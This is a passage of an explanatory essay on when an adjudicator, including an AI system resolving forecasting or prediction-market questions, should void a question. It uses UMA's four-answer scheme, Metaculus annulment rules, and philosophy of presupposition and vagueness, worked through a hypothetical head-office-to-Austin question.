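# When an AI adjudicator should declare a question unanswerable

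## What does it mean to declare a question unanswerable?

An adjudicator is a person, a body or an AI system whose answer to a question determines what other people receive. Examples include a judge who decides whether a tenant broke a lease and an insurer's assessor who decides whether a storm ruined a basement. Most questions that reach an adjudicator have an answer, but a few do not, for example because the writer assumed something false or chose words that fit two different events. An adjudicator voids a question by ruling that it has no valid answer under its own terms. The rules for void questions then determine who receives the money or right that depended on the answer.

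A forecaster gives a probability before the event. Sixty per cent is a respectable forecast, and a single outcome can't show it to be wrong. An adjudicator looks at the evidence afterwards and has to pick one entry from a fixed list. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave AI systems both jobs on the same 1,499 questions. In October 2025, AI agents researched the questions and language models assigned a probability to each. In January 2026, after the dates in the questions had passed, another set of agents searched the web for what had happened. They ruled Yes on 436 questions and No on 1,058, and annulled 5. The researchers could score the forecasts only against those rulings, so a wrong ruling can give a good forecaster a bad score.

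The wording of a question therefore matters more than in conversation. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, compares a question's resolution criteria (the written rules for what counts as Yes or No) to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, one of them will get a poor score, or lose money on a prediction market, through no fault of their own.

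### Prediction markets and their oracles

Suppose a prediction market sells Yes and No shares on the question "Will the company's new chief executive move its head office to Austin by 30 June?" A Yes share pays $1 if the market settles as Yes and nothing if it settles as No. If a Yes share costs 30 cents, a buyer risks 30 cents to gain 70, which is a good bet only for someone who puts the chance of a move above 30%. Anyone who puts it lower does better by selling, or by buying No. The price settles where the two sides balance, so people read it as a probability. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that 435,672 markets settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered.

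Polymarket's contracts are programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and a program cannot inspect an office building in Texas. It needs an oracle, a mechanism that supplies the outcome so that the market can pay out. Polymarket uses two. Markets on whether an asset's price will rise or fall over a set period take their start and end prices from a data feed run by the company Chainlink. They settle as Up if the end price equals or exceeds the start price and as Down otherwise, so the same prices always produce the same result. Nobody can write a rule that complete for questions about chief executives and head offices, so Polymarket's other markets use an oracle called UMA (short for Universal Market Access), which relies on people to interpret the rules.

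UMA is an "optimistic" oracle, meaning that it accepts an answer unless somebody objects. A proposer submits an answer, such as Yes, and posts a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the answer is wrong or premature. If nobody disputes the answer within two hours, it stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A disputer must post a bond of the same size. On Polymarket, the first dispute opens a second round with a new proposal, and a second dispute sends the question to a vote.

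The voters are holders of UMA's own token who have staked it, or locked it up as security. According to UMA, they cast secret votes over 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24, and an outcome wins once it has the support of at least 65% of the staked tokens. Voters on the losing side and stakers who don't vote forfeit part of their stake to the majority. Each voter therefore has a reason to predict what the others will consider the right answer, which in most cases is the right answer.

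Polymarket no longer lets everyone propose on every market, although its documentation says anyone may. According to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), Polymarket has since September 2025 been able to restrict proposals on a given market to a list of people who made at least five proposals in the previous six months and got at least 95% of them right. The list held 177 addresses in November 2025. Anyone can still dispute a proposal.

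UMA says it settles 99.8% of questions without a vote. The rest can still involve a lot of money. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 they retrieved from Polymarket in October 2025. The disputed events had a total trading volume of about $972 million.

### An answer menu with four entries

A yes/no question on UMA has four possible answers. UMA's *UMIP 107*, the rule that created this type of question, defines them. UMA's *Polymarket*, a guide for people who check proposals, gives the default values.

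| Entry | Meaning | Effect on a Yes share |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | No | Pays nothing |
| p2 | Yes | Pays $1 |
| p3 | The answer cannot be determined | Pays 50 cents |
| p4 | Too early | Pays nothing yet; the question stays open |

Traders usually call p3 "50-50", which is misleading. The 50 cents is how the market divides the money when neither side has won, not a voter's estimate that the office had an even chance of moving.

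UMA's guide illustrates the difference between p3 and p4 with the question "Was the weather nice on January 6th, 2022?" No rule defines nice weather, so the question will never have an answer. Voters asked on 7 January should return p3, but voters asked on 5 January should return p4, even though they can already see that waiting will not help. The choice depends only on the date, so a p4 ruling of "too early" does not imply that an answer will turn up later. Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* explains that once the deadline has passed, p4 is no longer available and voters must choose among the other three options.

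The two entries also differ in effect, since a p3 ruling is final but a question settled as p4 can go to the oracle again. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, audited the software that links UMA to the second version of Polymarket's contracts. When a question settles as p4, that software records no outcome. It limits the number of repeat requests but not how long a question may remain unresolved, so a market could in principle stay open for ever.

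Other oracles also distinguish a question with no answer from one asked too early. Polymarket has a separate oracle for sports, which requests the score of a game from UMA and settles several bets from the reply. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the UMA Sports Oracle Smart Contracts* (2025) describes two codes that UMA can return instead of a score. One means "no answer possible", for instance because the organisers cancelled the game, and splits the payout evenly among the outcomes. The other means "too early" and triggers a new request. A tied game also pays each side half in a bet on the winner, so the payout alone does not show whether the question had an answer. Reality.eth, an unrelated oracle, offers "invalid" for a question that nobody can answer and, in its newer versions, "answered too soon", after which a user can reopen the question.

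UMA (2025) reported that in more than 80% of disputes, the objection was that the proposal came too early, not that it was false.

### Voiding, abstaining, escalating, waiting

An adjudicator who answers neither Yes nor No may be doing any of four things, which are easy to confuse.

An adjudicator who voids the Austin question is claiming that neither Yes nor No is correct under the question's own terms. That claim can be mistaken, but if it is right, a better-informed adjudicator who read the same rules should agree with it.

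Abstaining reflects the adjudicator's own uncertainty and doesn't imply a fault in the question. Suppose an adjudicator is asked whether an office moved. It thinks the office probably did, but it puts its chance of being wrong at one in three and withholds an answer because that is too high. Another adjudicator with better sources could answer the same question under the same rules.

To escalate is to pass the question to another decider, usually a human. An adjudicator may escalate because it is unsure, or because it suspects that the question is void but has no authority to say so, and the escalation alone does not show which. In the experiment by Bosse and colleagues, three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro ruled on every question, and the 131 questions on which they did not agree went to an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Escalation postpones the choice among the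 remaining acts, because the last decider has nobody to pass the question to.

The fourth act is to rule that it is too early to answer, because the period the question covers has not ended. This can happen even when the adjudicator has perfect information and the question is perfectly drafted.

An adjudicator can tell these cases apart by asking what would have to change before somebody could answer. If the question came too early, more time has to pass. If the adjudicator abstained, the evidence or the adjudicator's skill has to improve. If the question is void, its wording has to change, but by then people have already staked money on the old wording.

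UMA's procedure allows all four acts, but not every participant can perform all of them. A would-be proposer who is unsure can abstain by leaving the question alone, without losing money. A disputer escalates. The token holders, who vote last, lose part of their stake if they do not vote, and their only option for "I don't know" is p3, which also has to mean "there is nothing to know". Designers of AI systems can blur the acts too. UMA (2025) built an experimental AI bot that picks from the same four options, and after four failed attempts at an answer the bot in effect abstains by labelling the market "Too Early".

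### Six ways for the Austin question to fail

Keep the wording of the question as it is and vary the facts.

1. The board appointed nobody, and the old chief executive is still in charge. The question has a false presupposition: for any of its offered answers to be correct, there must be a new chief executive, and there is none.
2. The new chief executive moved the head office to Austin, Minnesota, while many traders had Austin, Texas, in mind. This is ambiguity, a wording with two or more distinct readings.
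3. By 30 June half of the head office had moved and half had not. This is a borderline case, one to which the vague phrase "move its head office" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.
4. The firm dissolved in April, and the rules contain no clause for that. This is a gap in the rules.
5. A court sealed the lease and the staff records, and nobody who knows where the office is will talk. This is missing evidence.
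6. It is still May, and the office has not moved. The question has come too early.

In the case of the sealed records, the question has an answer that the adjudicator doesn't know. The office either moved or did not, people inside the company know which, and opening the files would settle it.

No file would help with the missing chief executive, the two Austins, the half-moved office or the dissolved firm. The adjudicator can know every fact in those cases, down to which desks went on which lorry, and still not know what to answer. The fault lies in the question, or in the rules that came with it. (The half-moved office sits here with a reservation. Some philosophers hold that vague words do have an exact boundary which nobody is able to locate, and on their view this case, too, is one of missing knowledge.)

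Ambiguous wording blocks an answer only when the facts make one reading true and the other false. If the firm had stayed in Chicago, the two Austins would not matter, because the answer would be No on either reading. If someone notices the ambiguity while trading is still open, Polymarket can publish a clarification, provided it does not change the question's fundamental intent. "Austin means Austin, Texas" would probably meet that condition, though a trader who had bought Yes with Minnesota in mind might disagree.

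The boundaries between the failures are also not sharp. With both the dissolved firm and the missing chief executive, something the author took for granted turned out not to hold. But a new chief executive did take office at the firm that later dissolved, and the problem there was an event the author had not provided for. Metaculus lists underspecified questions and overturned assumptions as separate grounds for annulling a question, and acknowledges that some of its examples fit more than one category. Plenty of people would answer No to both variants, because no new chief executive moved anything. Philosophers have argued for more than a century over whether that answer is right.

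Evidence can also be missing because the question is flawed. Bosse and colleagues had an expert forecaster check 100 of the questions by hand, and the forecaster found three that should be annulled, all because a source could not supply the necessary data. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted the collection of figures that would otherwise have appeared, so the question was not at fault. In the other two, the sources that the question accepted did not publish such figures, so the question had been defective from the start. A question's author can also prevent the problem. If the Austin rules had included the line "settles as No unless a public document shows the move", the answer would be a clear No because the records are sealed, whatever the truth about the office.

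In May, nothing is wrong with the question or the adjudicator's knowledge. An adjudicator could rule Yes on 10 May if the whole office had moved that day, but would normally have to wait until the end of June to rule No, because the office might still move before then.

Since April 2023, Metaculus has marked a question "Annulled" when reality is clear but the question is not, and "Ambiguous" when reality itself is unclear. The second label can mislead newcomers. The question with two Austins is ambiguous in the ordinary sense, but Metaculus would annul it, while the one with sealed records would resolve as Ambiguous. After 30 June, UMA's voters have only p3 for both cases, so a trader who collects 50 cents on the share cannot tell from the payout whether the question was bad or the evidence was out of reach.

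## If a question assumes something false, is the answer "no" or is there no answer?

If the board in the Austin question appointed no new chief executive, and 30 June passes with the head office still in Chicago, some traders will want the adjudicator to rule No and others will want a void ruling.

The philosophers' version of this dispute dates from 1905 and is about a king instead of the chief executive. France has no king, and the question is whether the sentence "The present King of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false.

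### Russell's three claims

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, answered that it is false. Anyone who uses the word "the" strictly, he argued, makes two claims besides the obvious one. A sentence of the form "the F is G" then amounts to three claims:

1. There is an F.
2. There is no more than one F.
3. Whatever is F is also G.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on descriptions gives the logical form of "The F is G" as ∃x(Fx & ∀y(Fy → x=y) & Gx). This means that something is F, nothing else is F, and that thing is G. Because "and" joins these claims, the whole sentence is false if any one of them is false.

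In the Austin question, F is "new chief executive of the company" and G is "moved the head office to Austin by 30 June". Nothing is F, so the statement that a Yes share stands for is false. If No wins whenever that statement is false, holders of No shares are paid.

Russell was trying to explain how a sentence can make sense when its subject does not exist. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong held that "the present King of France" stands for an object that does not exist. Russell objected that such objects lead to contradictions, since the existent King of France would both exist and not exist. The logician Gottlob Frege proposed that a phrase that picks out nothing should stand by convention for something else, such as the class with no members. Russell granted that this might cause no logical error but called it "plainly artificial". His own analysis replaces the phrase with claims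 about what exists, and those claims can be false in the ordinary way.

### Two things a No share can mean

France has no king, so the King of France would not appear on a list of all the bald things in the world or on a list of all the things that are not bald. Yet it seems that he must be either bald or not bald. Russell resolved this by arguing that "The King of France is not bald" has two readings, which differ in how much of the sentence the word "not" covers.

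- With narrow scope, it means that there is exactly one King of France and he is not bald. This is false.
- With wide scope, it means that it is not the case that there is exactly one King of France and he is bald. This is true.

A No share has the same two readings. One trader may buy No because she expects the new chief executive to like Chicago, and another because he expects the board to disagree all spring and appoint nobody. They buy the same share, but the second trader can win only if No has wide scope, meaning that it also covers the case where there is no new chief executive.

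On Russell's analysis, whether the No side should be paid depends on what No means. If it means "it is not the case that a new chief executive moved the office", No is true and that side should be paid. If it means "there is a new chief executive, who did not move the office", Yes and No are both false, and the adjudicator has no correct answer to give.

In conversation, people usually seem to have the narrow reading in mind. Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, uses the example of a guru at an airport. If I deny that you will pick up your guru, I take it for granted that you have one and deny only that you will pick him up, not the conjunction "you have a guru and you will pick him up". Questions work similarly. Someone who asks "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assumes that somebody stole them, and so does someone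 who replies that it wasn't the knave. But in a market with only Yes and No shares, a trader can easily take No to cover everything that is not Yes.

### Strawson's reply

Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, attacked Russell's analysis in *On Referring* (1950). He distinguished a sentence from its use. "The King of France is wise" has a meaning because there are rules for using it, and a speaker in 1700 could have used it to say something true or false about Louis XIV. A speaker who uses it today refers to no one, so the question of truth or falsity "cannot even arise", as the University of San Diego's *Strawson on Referring* summarises his view.

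Cohen (2008), in a set of teaching notes, contrasts the two theories. For Russell, "The King of France is bald" entails "There is a King of France", and a sentence that entails something false is itself false. For Strawson, the sentence presupposes that there is a king, and a sentence with a false presupposition has no truth value. Strawson admitted that this was "a very special and odd sense of 'imply'".

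Strawson's evidence was how people talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he thought that a listener told that the king of France is wise would often reply "What do you mean?" or "You must be under a misapprehension" rather than "That is false". The encyclopedia adds that when a man stands beside the family car and announces that it will not start, he is not informing his family that they own a car.

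Suppose somebody asks a director of the company on 1 July whether the new chief executive has moved the head office. The director would probably say "There isn't a new one", and might think a bare "No" misleading. Strawson would say the question has no answer, because it falsely assumes that there is a new chief executive.

Russell dismissed this view, and Tensmeyer's *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* quotes his reply that the use of the word "false" here is "purely a verbal question". That may be fair between two philosophers who agree that France has no king and differ only over what to call the sentence. But when a market pays a dollar if the answer is "false", traders who agree on every fact can still lose money because of how the word is used.

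Strawson later put less weight on the missing truth value. In a 1964 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he maintained that speakers presuppose that the king exists rather than assert it, but he said this holds whether or not one thinks the failed presupposition leaves the statement without a truth value. An adjudicator can therefore accept his account of what speakers do and still need a further reason to void the question.

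### Direct answers and corrections

Russell and Strawson argued about statements, whereas an adjudicator deals with a question and a list of permitted answers. Charles Hamblin, in *Questions* (1958), proposed that to know what a question means is to know what counts as an answer to it, and that the possible answers exclude one another and together cover all the possibilities. If a question's answers meet both conditions, exactly one of them is right.

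Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (1976) allows for questions that have no right answer. They define a direct answer as a statement that answers the question completely and gives only what it asks for. A question presupposes whatever must be true for at least one of its direct answers to be true. "Did the new chief executive choose Austin or Denver?" has two direct answers and presupposes that there is a new chief executive who chose one of the two cities. If there is no new chief executive, neither direct answer is true. The right response is a corrective answer, which denies the presupposition, such as "There is no new chief executive." Picking Denver because the evidence for Austin is weaker would be a mistake, however carefully the adjudicator weighed the evidence.

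Belnap and Steel call a question safe if logic alone guarantees that one of its direct answers is true, and risky if it does not. A plain yes/no question, whose direct answers are a statement and its negation, is safe in classical logic, where every statement is either true or false. The Austin question is therefore safe if No has wide scope, and a missing chief executive cannot make it void. With narrow scope it is risky. (Strawson would not accept the shortcut, because he denies that a statement about a missing person is either true or false, and negating it does not help.)

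The adjudicator therefore has to establish what the second answer means before judging whether it is correct, and the label "No" on a share does not settle that. If the adjudicator concludes that both answers fail, UMA's p3 is the closest available option, but it omits the useful part of the correction, which is which assumption was false.

### Why a missing chief executive feels like a No

Many people's first reaction to the Austin case is that the answer is obviously No. Strawson noticed the same reaction to some of his own sentences. "The king of France visited the Exhibition yesterday" seems to have no truth value, yet "The Exhibition was visited by the king of France yesterday" sounds false. *Not so squeamish, Your Majesty* (Thalmann, 2025) reviews the explanations philosophers and linguists have offered.

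Strawson explained the difference in 1964 by the sentence's topic, or what it is about. If a sentence is about the king of France and there is no king, there is nothing to assess. If it is about the exhibition, we can check the visitors and find no king of France among them. On this view, the same wording could deserve different rulings in different contexts. In a series of markets on where large companies will be headquartered, the Austin question is about an office, and the answer is No. In a series on what new chief executives will do in their first months, it is about a person who does not exist, and the question is void.

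The sentence "The king of France is sitting in that chair" is a problem for the topic account. "The king of France" comes first and is the grammatical subject, which suggests that the king is the topic, yet the sentence sounds false. Defenders of the account reply that a charitable listener treats the chair as the topic. They may be right, but if listeners choose whichever topic lets the sentence be true or false, an adjudicator can't use topic to predict much.

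Kai von Fintel offered a different explanation in *Would you Believe It?* (2004). As Thalmann sets it out, the sentence has no truth value in either case, but people go through a further step before they respond. They imagine that they have discovered that the presupposition is true after all, and they revise their other beliefs to fit. Applied to Austin, the revision runs like this:

1. Drop the belief that there is no new chief executive.
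2. Drop whatever conflicts with there being one, such as the belief that the old one is still in charge.
3. Drop whatever one believed only because there was no new chief executive, unless an inspection of something at hand could show it to be true.
4. Add the belief that there is a new chief executive, and draw the consequences.

People reject a sentence as false if it is false in every situation that fits their revised beliefs. Suppose they are asked whether a company's new chief executive moved the head office to Austin, when there is no new chief executive. If they revise their beliefs to allow for one, they still believe the head office is in Chicago, because anybody can go and look at the building. Whoever the new chief executive might be, that person has not moved the office to Austin, so people answer "no".

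The question "Does the company's new chief executive own a boat?" also falsely assumes that the company has a new chief executive, but "no" doesn't sound right here. There is nothing to inspect, and some of the people the board might have appointed own boats while others don't.

Holton (2005) warns in teaching notes that to apply von Fintel's test, we have to consider what we would conclude if we came to believe the presupposition, which differs from what would have happened if it had been true. If we learned today that the board's favourite candidate had secretly held the post since March, we would still conclude that the office is in Chicago. A disappointed Yes trader may argue that she had promised to move to Austin and would have done it, which could well be right but has no bearing on the test.

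Von Fintel also argued that the presupposition is still there when people call the sentence false. A listener can answer the remark about the exhibition with "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea France was still a monarchy." This kind of protest suits something the speaker took for granted, but sounds odd as a reply to the main point of a remark. So a sense that the answer is No does not refute Strawson. It may only show that people would have a reason to reject the Yes statement even if the assumption were true.

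His account also has a counterexample. In *Descriptions, truth value intuitions, and questions*, Schoubye (2009) argued that neither Russell's analysis nor Strawson's correctly predicts people's judgements in every case. One of his examples is "The King of France wants to steal your car", which sounds false even though nobody can examine the wishes of a man who does not exist. As Thalmann reports it, Schoubye suggests that someone trying to resolve a question cares mainly whether an answer is true, and does not distinguish false answers from those that rest on a false assumption. This would be a good description of a trader who holds Yes shares.

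Experiments give Russell more support than one might expect, given that many textbooks now treat Strawson's side as standard. Thalmann describes a study by Abrusán and Szendrői (2013) in which people took a quiz on king-of-France sentences, answering "true", "false" or "can't say". Participants overwhelmingly chose "false" for the positive sentences. For "The king of France is not bald", 44.9% chose "false" and 33.9% "can't say". Someone who calls both a sentence and its negation false is following Russell's analysis with narrow-scope negation. But a quiz discourages people from choosing "can't say", and the study had no control sentences to show how people use that option when there is a clear truth-value gap.

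Thalmann tried to fix both problems. In the first of two experiments, 24 people saw grids of symbols with German sentences such as "The triangle is directly to the left of the square". They rated each sentence on a slider from "completely false" through "neither completely true nor completely false" to "completely true". When the grid contained no triangle, they rated the sentence much as they rated plainly false ones. When more than one symbol fitted the description, their ratings resembled those for sentences that earlier work had shown to leave a gap. These results are hard to reconcile with Russell's theory, which makes the sentence false in both cases, or with the standard version of the theory held by Strawson's followers, which leaves a gap in both.

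In the Austin example, this suggests that people would say No if the board appointed nobody, but would hesitate if it appointed two joint chief executives and only one of them carried out the move. But the grids are more like the head office example than the boat example, because participants could see that no triangle stood beside the square. The result is therefore weaker evidence about questions where an adjudicator has nothing to look at.

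### The bet that is called off

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who treated probabilities as betting odds, approached the problem through bets. Suppose I bet that if I throw a coin, it will show heads, and then I never throw it. I have neither won nor lost. De Finetti concluded that such a bet needs a third result besides won and lost, and that the corresponding statement needs a third value besides true and false. *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) traces this idea to a typescript that de Finetti dated 16 September 1928.

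De Finetti called a conditional statement a "tri-event" and wrote it C/A, where A is the condition and C is what the bettor predicts. *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2019) quotes his 1936 definition, in which C/A is true if A and C are both true, false if A is true and C is false, and null if A is false, whether or not C is true. For example, a bet that a new chief executive would move the head office to Austin is off if no new one is appointed, even if the old one moves it there himself.

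Let A be "the company appoints a new chief executive" and C be "that person moves the head office to Austin by 30 June". Two close variants of de Finetti's rule each have only two outcomes. One pays Yes only if A and C are both true, which makes the question a conjunction. The other pays Yes unless A is true and C is false, which is the "material conditional", logicians' simplest version of "if".

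| By 30 June | Conjunction | De Finetti's conditional | Material conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new chief executive moved the office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new chief executive did not move it | No | No | No |
| No new chief executive | No | Void | Yes |

If a conditional question is read as a conjunction, a false condition makes the answer No, as in Russell's account, where No means only that the whole claim is false. Under de Finetti's conditional, the question has no answer in that case, as in Strawson's account. Baratgin notes that de Finetti's tri-event can represent simple presuppositions as well as explicit conditions. Hardly anyone would expect a market to use the material conditional, since Yes would then win because the board failed to act.

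A void question works exactly like a called-off bet only if the market refunds traders, because a bettor whose bet is called off gains and loses nothing. De Finetti relied on this when he derived conditional probability from the prices people would accept for such bets. If the market instead pays 50 cents a share when a question is void, a trader who bought Yes at 30 cents makes 20 cents a share.

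The evidence is mixed on whether de Finetti's table describes what "if" means in English. Égré and colleagues report an experiment by Baratgin, Over and Politzer (2013) in which people judged conditionals "true", "false" or "neither", and the table fitted their answers better than its rivals did. But most people would call "If Paul is in Paris, then Paul is in France" true even when Paul is in Berlin, whereas the table makes it null. Égré and colleagues reply that people call it true because a speaker can assert it with complete confidence. The table needs no such defence when applied to bets, because the condition of the bet fails if Paul is in Berlin, however safe the bet was.

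The table also covers a case that betting practice does not decide. An example is the question "If the company's new chief executive is an outsider, will the head office move to Austin?" when there is no new chief executive but the office moves anyway. If Strawson is right, the condition is neither true nor false. De Finetti's table makes the whole question null. Two later logicians, Cooper and Cantwell, proposed a table on which it takes the value of the second half, so the answer would be Yes. As Égré and colleagues point out, the comparison with bets does not justify de Finetti's choice here, because it covers only conditions that are clearly true or clearly false. A market with one condition inside another would need a written rule for this case.

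### What the rules can settle in advance

In lectures from 1932, translated by Baratgin, de Finetti gave the example of two people betting on whether team A will win a football match. They can agree that a draw voids the bet, but the words "team A will win" don't require this. Without the agreement, a draw would mean that team A had not won, and its backer would lose. The bettors themselves choose to make "one of the teams wins" a condition of the bet rather than part of what they are betting on.

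Whoever writes the Austin question can do the same in one line. "If no one is appointed, this resolves No" turns the question into a conjunction. "If no one is appointed, all traders receive a refund" turns it into a called-off bet. Either rule overrides whatever the grammar of "the new chief executive" suggests. An adjudicator who voided the question despite the first rule, because Strawson held that statements about a nonexistent king are neither true nor false, would be plainly wrong. In Belnap and Steel's terms, the writer has replaced the list of direct answers. This is Frege's method of assigning a result by convention when a phrase refers to nothing. Russell's objection that the method is artificial matters when analysing English, but not when drafting a contract.

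A general clause is harder to apply. Suppose the rules read "This resolves Yes if the new chief executive moves the head office to Austin by 30 June. Otherwise, it resolves No." On the literal, wide-scope reading, "otherwise" covers every case where the Yes condition is not met, including the case where there is no new chief executive. A trader could object that the author was thinking only of what a new chief executive might do, but the word has no such limit, so the trader would need support from elsewhere in the rules.

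The dispute between Russell and Strawson therefore affects the payout only under some definitions of No.

| No wins if ... | Russell | Strawson |
|---|---|---|
| the Yes statement is not true | No | No |
| the Yes statement is false | No | Void |
| the new chief executive left the head office where it was | Void | Void |

The two views disagree only when a No answer requires the Yes statement to be false. "Not true" and "false" are different tests only if a statement can be neither true nor false, and few people who draft market rules will have considered that possibility. They can avoid the problem by writing that the answer is No if the Yes statement is "not true".

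If the rules don't define No, the adjudicator has to decide what the traders could reasonably have taken it to mean. The evidence about ordinary judgements is more useful for this than either theory of truth, because the traders bought their shares on an ordinary reading of the words. That evidence supports No for the head office that anyone can see in Chicago and a void ruling for the boat. UMA's voters have another reason to follow ordinary judgements, because they do best when they side with the majority. But the evidence is thin, and none of it comes from people with money on the answer.

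An explicit rule also covers only the failure its author foresaw. "If no one is appointed, this resolves No" does not settle the question if the board appoints two joint chief executives and one of them moves to Austin with half the staff.

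## When does vague or ambiguous wording leave a question without an answer?

Suppose the board appoints a single chief executive, who moves half of the head office to Austin, Texas, by 30 June and leaves the other half in Chicago. The question's assumptions are all true, and every trader accepts the facts. The traders can still disagree about whether the office moved, because the rules don't define a move.

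The French mathematician Émile Borel discussed questions like this in 1907, including the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) reports that he considered them "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". A market that sells Yes and No shares requires such an answer.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) distinguished vagueness from ambiguity by inventing meanings for the word "nice" as applied to numbers. If numbers above 15 are nice, numbers below 13 are not, and no rule covers 13, 14 and 15, the word is vague because its meaning is incomplete. If "nice" instead has two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", it is ambiguous, although the definitions disagree only about the number 15.

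According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a speaker can resolve an ambiguity without departing from the word's literal meaning, but cannot resolve a borderline case this way. If the Austin question's writer explains in July that she meant Austin, Texas, she is choosing between two cities with that name. But if she explains that "move" meant 60% of the staff, she is adding a rule, because no ordinary sense of "move" includes that figure.

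Underspecification means that the rules leave something out, which is often harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with three sisters who says he will visit one of them. His statement is clear even though he hasn't said which sister, and a visit to any of the three makes it true. The Austin question likewise doesn't specify a building, so any building in Austin counts. The omission matters when the answer depends on the missing detail. "Will the company be the largest in Texas?" has no answer until someone chooses between revenue, staff and market value, unless the same company leads on all three.

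The half-moved office is mainly a case of vagueness. It is unclear how much of the office has to move, and also what to count, since a head office consists of staff, directors, a legal address and furniture. Égré describes words with this second kind of vagueness as multidimensional, meaning that speakers can differ over which features matter and how to weigh them. He cites a 1978 experiment in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and some contradicted themselves.

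A case that looks borderline may only need more investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the seemingly borderline example of where a snake's tail begins, which an anatomist can find by tracing down from the rib cage. An adjudicator who sees moving vans outside both buildings should get the staff list before calling the case borderline. The wording can be the cause of the dispute only if the dispute remains once all the facts are known.

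### A boundary that nobody can find

Philosophical theories of vagueness try to solve an ancient puzzle, the paradox of the heap. Here is the paradox applied to a head office with 400 staff.

1. If no employee has transferred to Austin, the head office has not moved.
2. If the head office has not moved after some number of transfers, one more transfer does not change that.
3. Therefore, after 400 transfers, the head office has not moved.

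The conclusion is absurd, so something is wrong with the argument, most likely the second step. But in classical logic, if the second step is false, there is some exact number of transfers at which the office goes from not having moved to having moved.

Epistemicists accept this. Their best-known defender, Timothy Williamson, holds in his *Précis of "Vagueness"* that a vague statement about a borderline case is true or false, but we cannot know which. He argues that knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose the boundary is at 212 transfers. An observer who judges at 212 that the office has moved is right, but she would have made the same judgement at 211 and been wrong, so she is right by luck and does not know that the office has moved. The boundary depends on how a great many people use the word "move", and Williamson compares it to the weather months ahead, which depends on too many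 small causes for anyone to predict.

If epistemicism is correct, the question about the half-moved office has a right answer, Yes or No, as does the question about the office whose records a court has sealed. An adjudicator who doesn't know the answer should therefore abstain, and has no ground for voiding the question. Escalating it wouldn't help, because nobody can ever discover the boundary of "move", whereas a judge can unseal records. Epistemicism also wouldn't change the payout on UMA, where voters would choose p3 either way. On Metaculus, it would change only the label, from "Annulled" to "Ambiguous".

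The main objection is that such boundaries are hard to believe in. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, argued that epistemicists must explain both why anyone should think the boundaries exist and why we lack even a clear idea of what it would be to find one. Margins for error help explain why we don't know where a boundary is, but they presuppose that there is one. Epistemicists reply that someone who bets against each number from 1 to 400 being the boundary, and expects to win every time, is committed to an office that never moves, even after everyone has left Chicago. She must therefore lose one of the bets. This is a good argument for taking the boundary seriously as a matter of logic, but it is less useful to an adjudicator, who could not say which bet had lost.

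It is also doubtful that ignorance keeps people from answering in such cases. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes someone who can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full. A person who cannot see it asks whether it is "pretty full". An honest respondent will expect either "yes" or "no" to mislead, because each makes the listener less confident that the glass is between 60% and 70% full. A bare Yes on the Austin question would likewise suggest to anyone who later read the record that the office had gone.

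### True wherever the line falls

Fine's own theory, supervaluationism, does not assume a hidden boundary. A vague word can be made precise in many admissible ways. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. The adjudicator can therefore answer Yes when 390 of the 400 staff have moved, without choosing an exact line, because every sensible line gives that answer. If 200 have moved, some sensible lines make the answer Yes and others make it No, so the question has no answer.

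Fine treats ambiguity in much the same way. He counts an ambiguous sentence as true if it is true on each of its meanings, and he calls vagueness "ambiguity on a grand and systematic scale". So an adjudicator can use the same method for the two Austins and the half-moved office, although the first case has two readings and the second has indefinitely many.

The theory also shows how a question can satisfy the rules of classical logic and still have no answer. "The office moved or it did not" is true because it holds wherever we draw the line, but neither half is true on its own. On Fine's account, a plain yes/no question is therefore not safe in Belnap and Steel's sense. Logic guarantees only that the whole "or" statement is true, and a market needs one of the halves to be true before it can pay out.

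Critics find supervaluationism suspicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a supervaluationist must say "there is a number of days after which a child stops being a child" and then add that she doesn't mean there is really a sharp threshold. The philosopher Michael Tye objected to the treatment of ambiguity, arguing that a sentence isn't necessarily true as it stands just because it would be true however we disambiguated it. Tye may be right about truth, but an adjudicator only has to decide a payout, and no trader has grounds to complain when every reading gives the same one.

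Higher-order vagueness is a more serious difficulty for an adjudicator. "More than half of the staff" is an admissible way to make "moved the head office" precise, and "at least one employee" is not. It is unclear whether "at least a third" is admissible, because "admissible" is itself vague. There are therefore borderline cases of being a borderline case. A void option replaces the disputed line between Yes and No with two lines, one between Yes and void and another between void and No. With a split payout, crossing either line changes the payout by 50 cents a share instead of a dollar, so less is at stake in each dispute, but disputes can arise in more places.

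Some philosophers, including Wright, deny that these further layers exist. Fine accepts them and suggests stopping the regress by treating anything that "smacks of being a borderline case" as a clear borderline case. An adjudicator that did this would void a question whenever it was doubtful whether the question had an answer. Its Yes and No rulings would be very secure, but it would void more questions.

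### Partly true, and partly paid

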